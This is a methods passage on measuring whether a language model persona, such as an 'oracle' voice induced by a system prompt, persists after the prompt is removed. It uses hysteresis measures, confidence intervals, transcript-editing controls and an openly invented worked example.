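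*CrystalMem* (2026) measures a whole loop, though for an agent's memory rather than its character. The researchers cut the memory store to a quarter of its size, restored it, and calculated the area between the performance curves for the two phases. They took the absolute value only after adding up the area, so positive and negative parts can cancel if the curves cross. Adding up the absolute gaps at each step avoids this.

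Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, calculated a hysteresis area for conversations. A small language model went through a fixed 25-turn script in which the user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Software outside the model kept a running mood score and inserted it into the prompt at every turn. In some versions the score had momentum, set by a number μ:

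next velocity = μ · velocity + (1 − μ) · (current signal − mood)

| Version | Hysteresis area | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Stored mood, no momentum | 4.36 | 5 of 5 |
| μ = 0.8 | 6.85 | 5 of 5 |
| μ = 0.95 | 21.19 | 0 of 5 |

Subaharan built in the persistence, so the areas reflect the update rule and are not evidence that language models have basins. The recovery figures also need careful interpretation. The version with no stored mood is counted as never recovering, but its mood stayed near zero throughout, so it had little to recover from. Where recovery did occur, it came at turn 14, the same turn the user became friendlier, so the user may have pushed the mood back up. An experiment on real persistence should first check that the model moved, then send neutral messages and see whether the change lasts.

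### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter wants to know whether a model that has started to speak as an oracle will keep doing so. The experimenter collects ten side-probe answers and measures the share that a judge model labels as the oracle's. In undisturbed conversations this share is 0.2 or less about 90% of the time, so the experimenter sets the top of the usual range at 0.2.

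For six turns, a 50-word system prompt tells the model to speak as an oracle. The experimenter then deletes the prompt, keeps the six replies, and continues 100 copies of the transcript with the same ten neutral messages. At turn 10 after the withdrawal, 62 copies are back in the usual range. The Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

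With p = 0.62, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.71. This interval reflects only the random variation between continuations of one transcript. To generalise about the model, the experimenter would have to repeat the test from many different conversations.

Counting 38% of the copies as escaped overstates the effect of the oracle prompt if some undisturbed copies are also outside the range at that point. If 10 of 100 undisturbed copies are outside, net escape is 28 points, with an interval of about 16 to 39. If 35 are outside, which is close to the stochastic floor in Kaplanski's loops, net escape is only 3 points, with an interval of about −10 to 16, and the same 62 returns would provide no good evidence that the prompt had any lasting effect.

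Suppose that the floor is 10% and the experimenter keeps the conversations going.

| Turns after withdrawal | Pushed copies in the usual range | Undisturbed copies in the usual range | Net escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 28 points |
| 20 | 77 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 14 points |
| 40 | 88 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 2 points |

The verdict is now transient displacement. The model was returning all along, and the first check came too early.

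If only 61 pushed copies were in the range at turn 40, the change would have long outlasted the prompt, but text in the conversation could still be sustaining it. To test this, the experimenter would take the 39 copies outside the range and replace the six replies written under the prompt with neutral text of the same length. About 10 of the 39 are probably outside by chance, so if roughly 29 still speak as the oracle ten turns later, the persona no longer depends on those six replies. If only five do, the six replies were sustaining it.

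Another test would distinguish a basin from a persona that stays wherever the last disturbance leaves it. The experimenter replaces the latest two oracle replies with assistant-like ones and watches the next ten turns. If the oracle persona weakens and then recovers its earlier strength, the experimenter counts the shift as an escape.

### Separating a basin from text still in view

Editing the old replies helps to show whether a persona sustains itself or the model is only weighing what it reads. Each kind of edit needs some care:

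- **Delete the old text.** In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, telling the model to start afresh restored clean behaviour in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, and so did a retraction by the user. Full deletion restored it in all 14, as expected, so the useful version removes only the text from the period of the push. The user's messages and the model's replies should go in separate runs, because that study could not tell which of them had kept the wrong answer alive.
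- **Paraphrase it.** Rewriting the oracle's replies in plain prose keeps their content and removes their style. In one check in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, the wrong answer moved to a new letter in the list of options. The models still favoured the answer and chose its old letter only about as often as chance, so they were not just copying a letter.
- **Reattribute it.** Speaker labels can have a large effect by themselves. When Luo and Laban gave each model a history that consistently marked which lines were its own, cases of one speaker taking over the other's role fell from 82% of sampled conversations to none in a pairing of two GPT-4o-mini models. The experimenter should therefore relabel some unrelated text as well, for comparison.
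- **Match the length.** Neutral text of the same length should replace anything deleted, and the undisturbed copies should be equally long. Otherwise, a shorter transcript could explain the result.

An apparent recovery can also overshoot the model's undisturbed behaviour. In another part of *Reset Is Not Recovery*, adding trusted evidence for the right answer raised accuracy from 0.368 to 0.929 with all the pressure still in the transcript, but it also made the wrong answer less likely than in a clean conversation, by 0.055. A model that moves past its undisturbed range, in the direction opposite to the original pressure, has probably received a new push.

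### From results to a verdict

| After withdrawal, with the old replies kept | After removing text from the push as well | In a new chat with no saved text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fades over several turns | No further change once it has faded | Absent | Transient displacement |
| Steady during the push, gone almost at once afterwards | Still gone | Absent | Held displacement, sustained by the prompt or steering |
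| Stays | Fades | Absent | Held displacement, sustained by the old text |
| Stays, but a small disturbance weakens it for good | Weakens in proportion to what is removed | Absent | Held displacement, sustained by the transcript as a whole |
| Stays, and recovers from small disturbances | Stays, sustained by newer replies | Absent | Escape |
| Stays | Stays | Present | Changed landscape |

"Fades" and "stays" here describe the effect compared with undisturbed copies, over a follow-up long enough for a slow return to the original behaviour to finish. Copies of one transcript may split between two patterns, in which case the result is a probability of escape.

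### Where the comparison with cells breaks down

Biologists can leave a cell in a dish and watch it, but a model's return time is counted in replies, and each reply responds to someone's message. The script of follow-up messages therefore matters much more than a culture medium that treated and untreated cells share.

If 38 of 100 copies of a transcript end up as the oracle, that directly estimates a 38% chance that one conversation will, because copies don't multiply or compete as cells do. Biologists can get the equivalent estimate for a cell only by tracking separate families of cells.

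A model with fixed weights can store a new state only in its context, unlike a converted cell, which stores its new state in its proteins and in the chemical tags on its DNA. An escape during a conversation therefore changes how the transcript will continue but doesn't change the network.

A persona's basin could also become deeper or shallower during the measurement because the transcript keeps growing, so a basin stability measured at turn 10 may no longer hold at turn 200.
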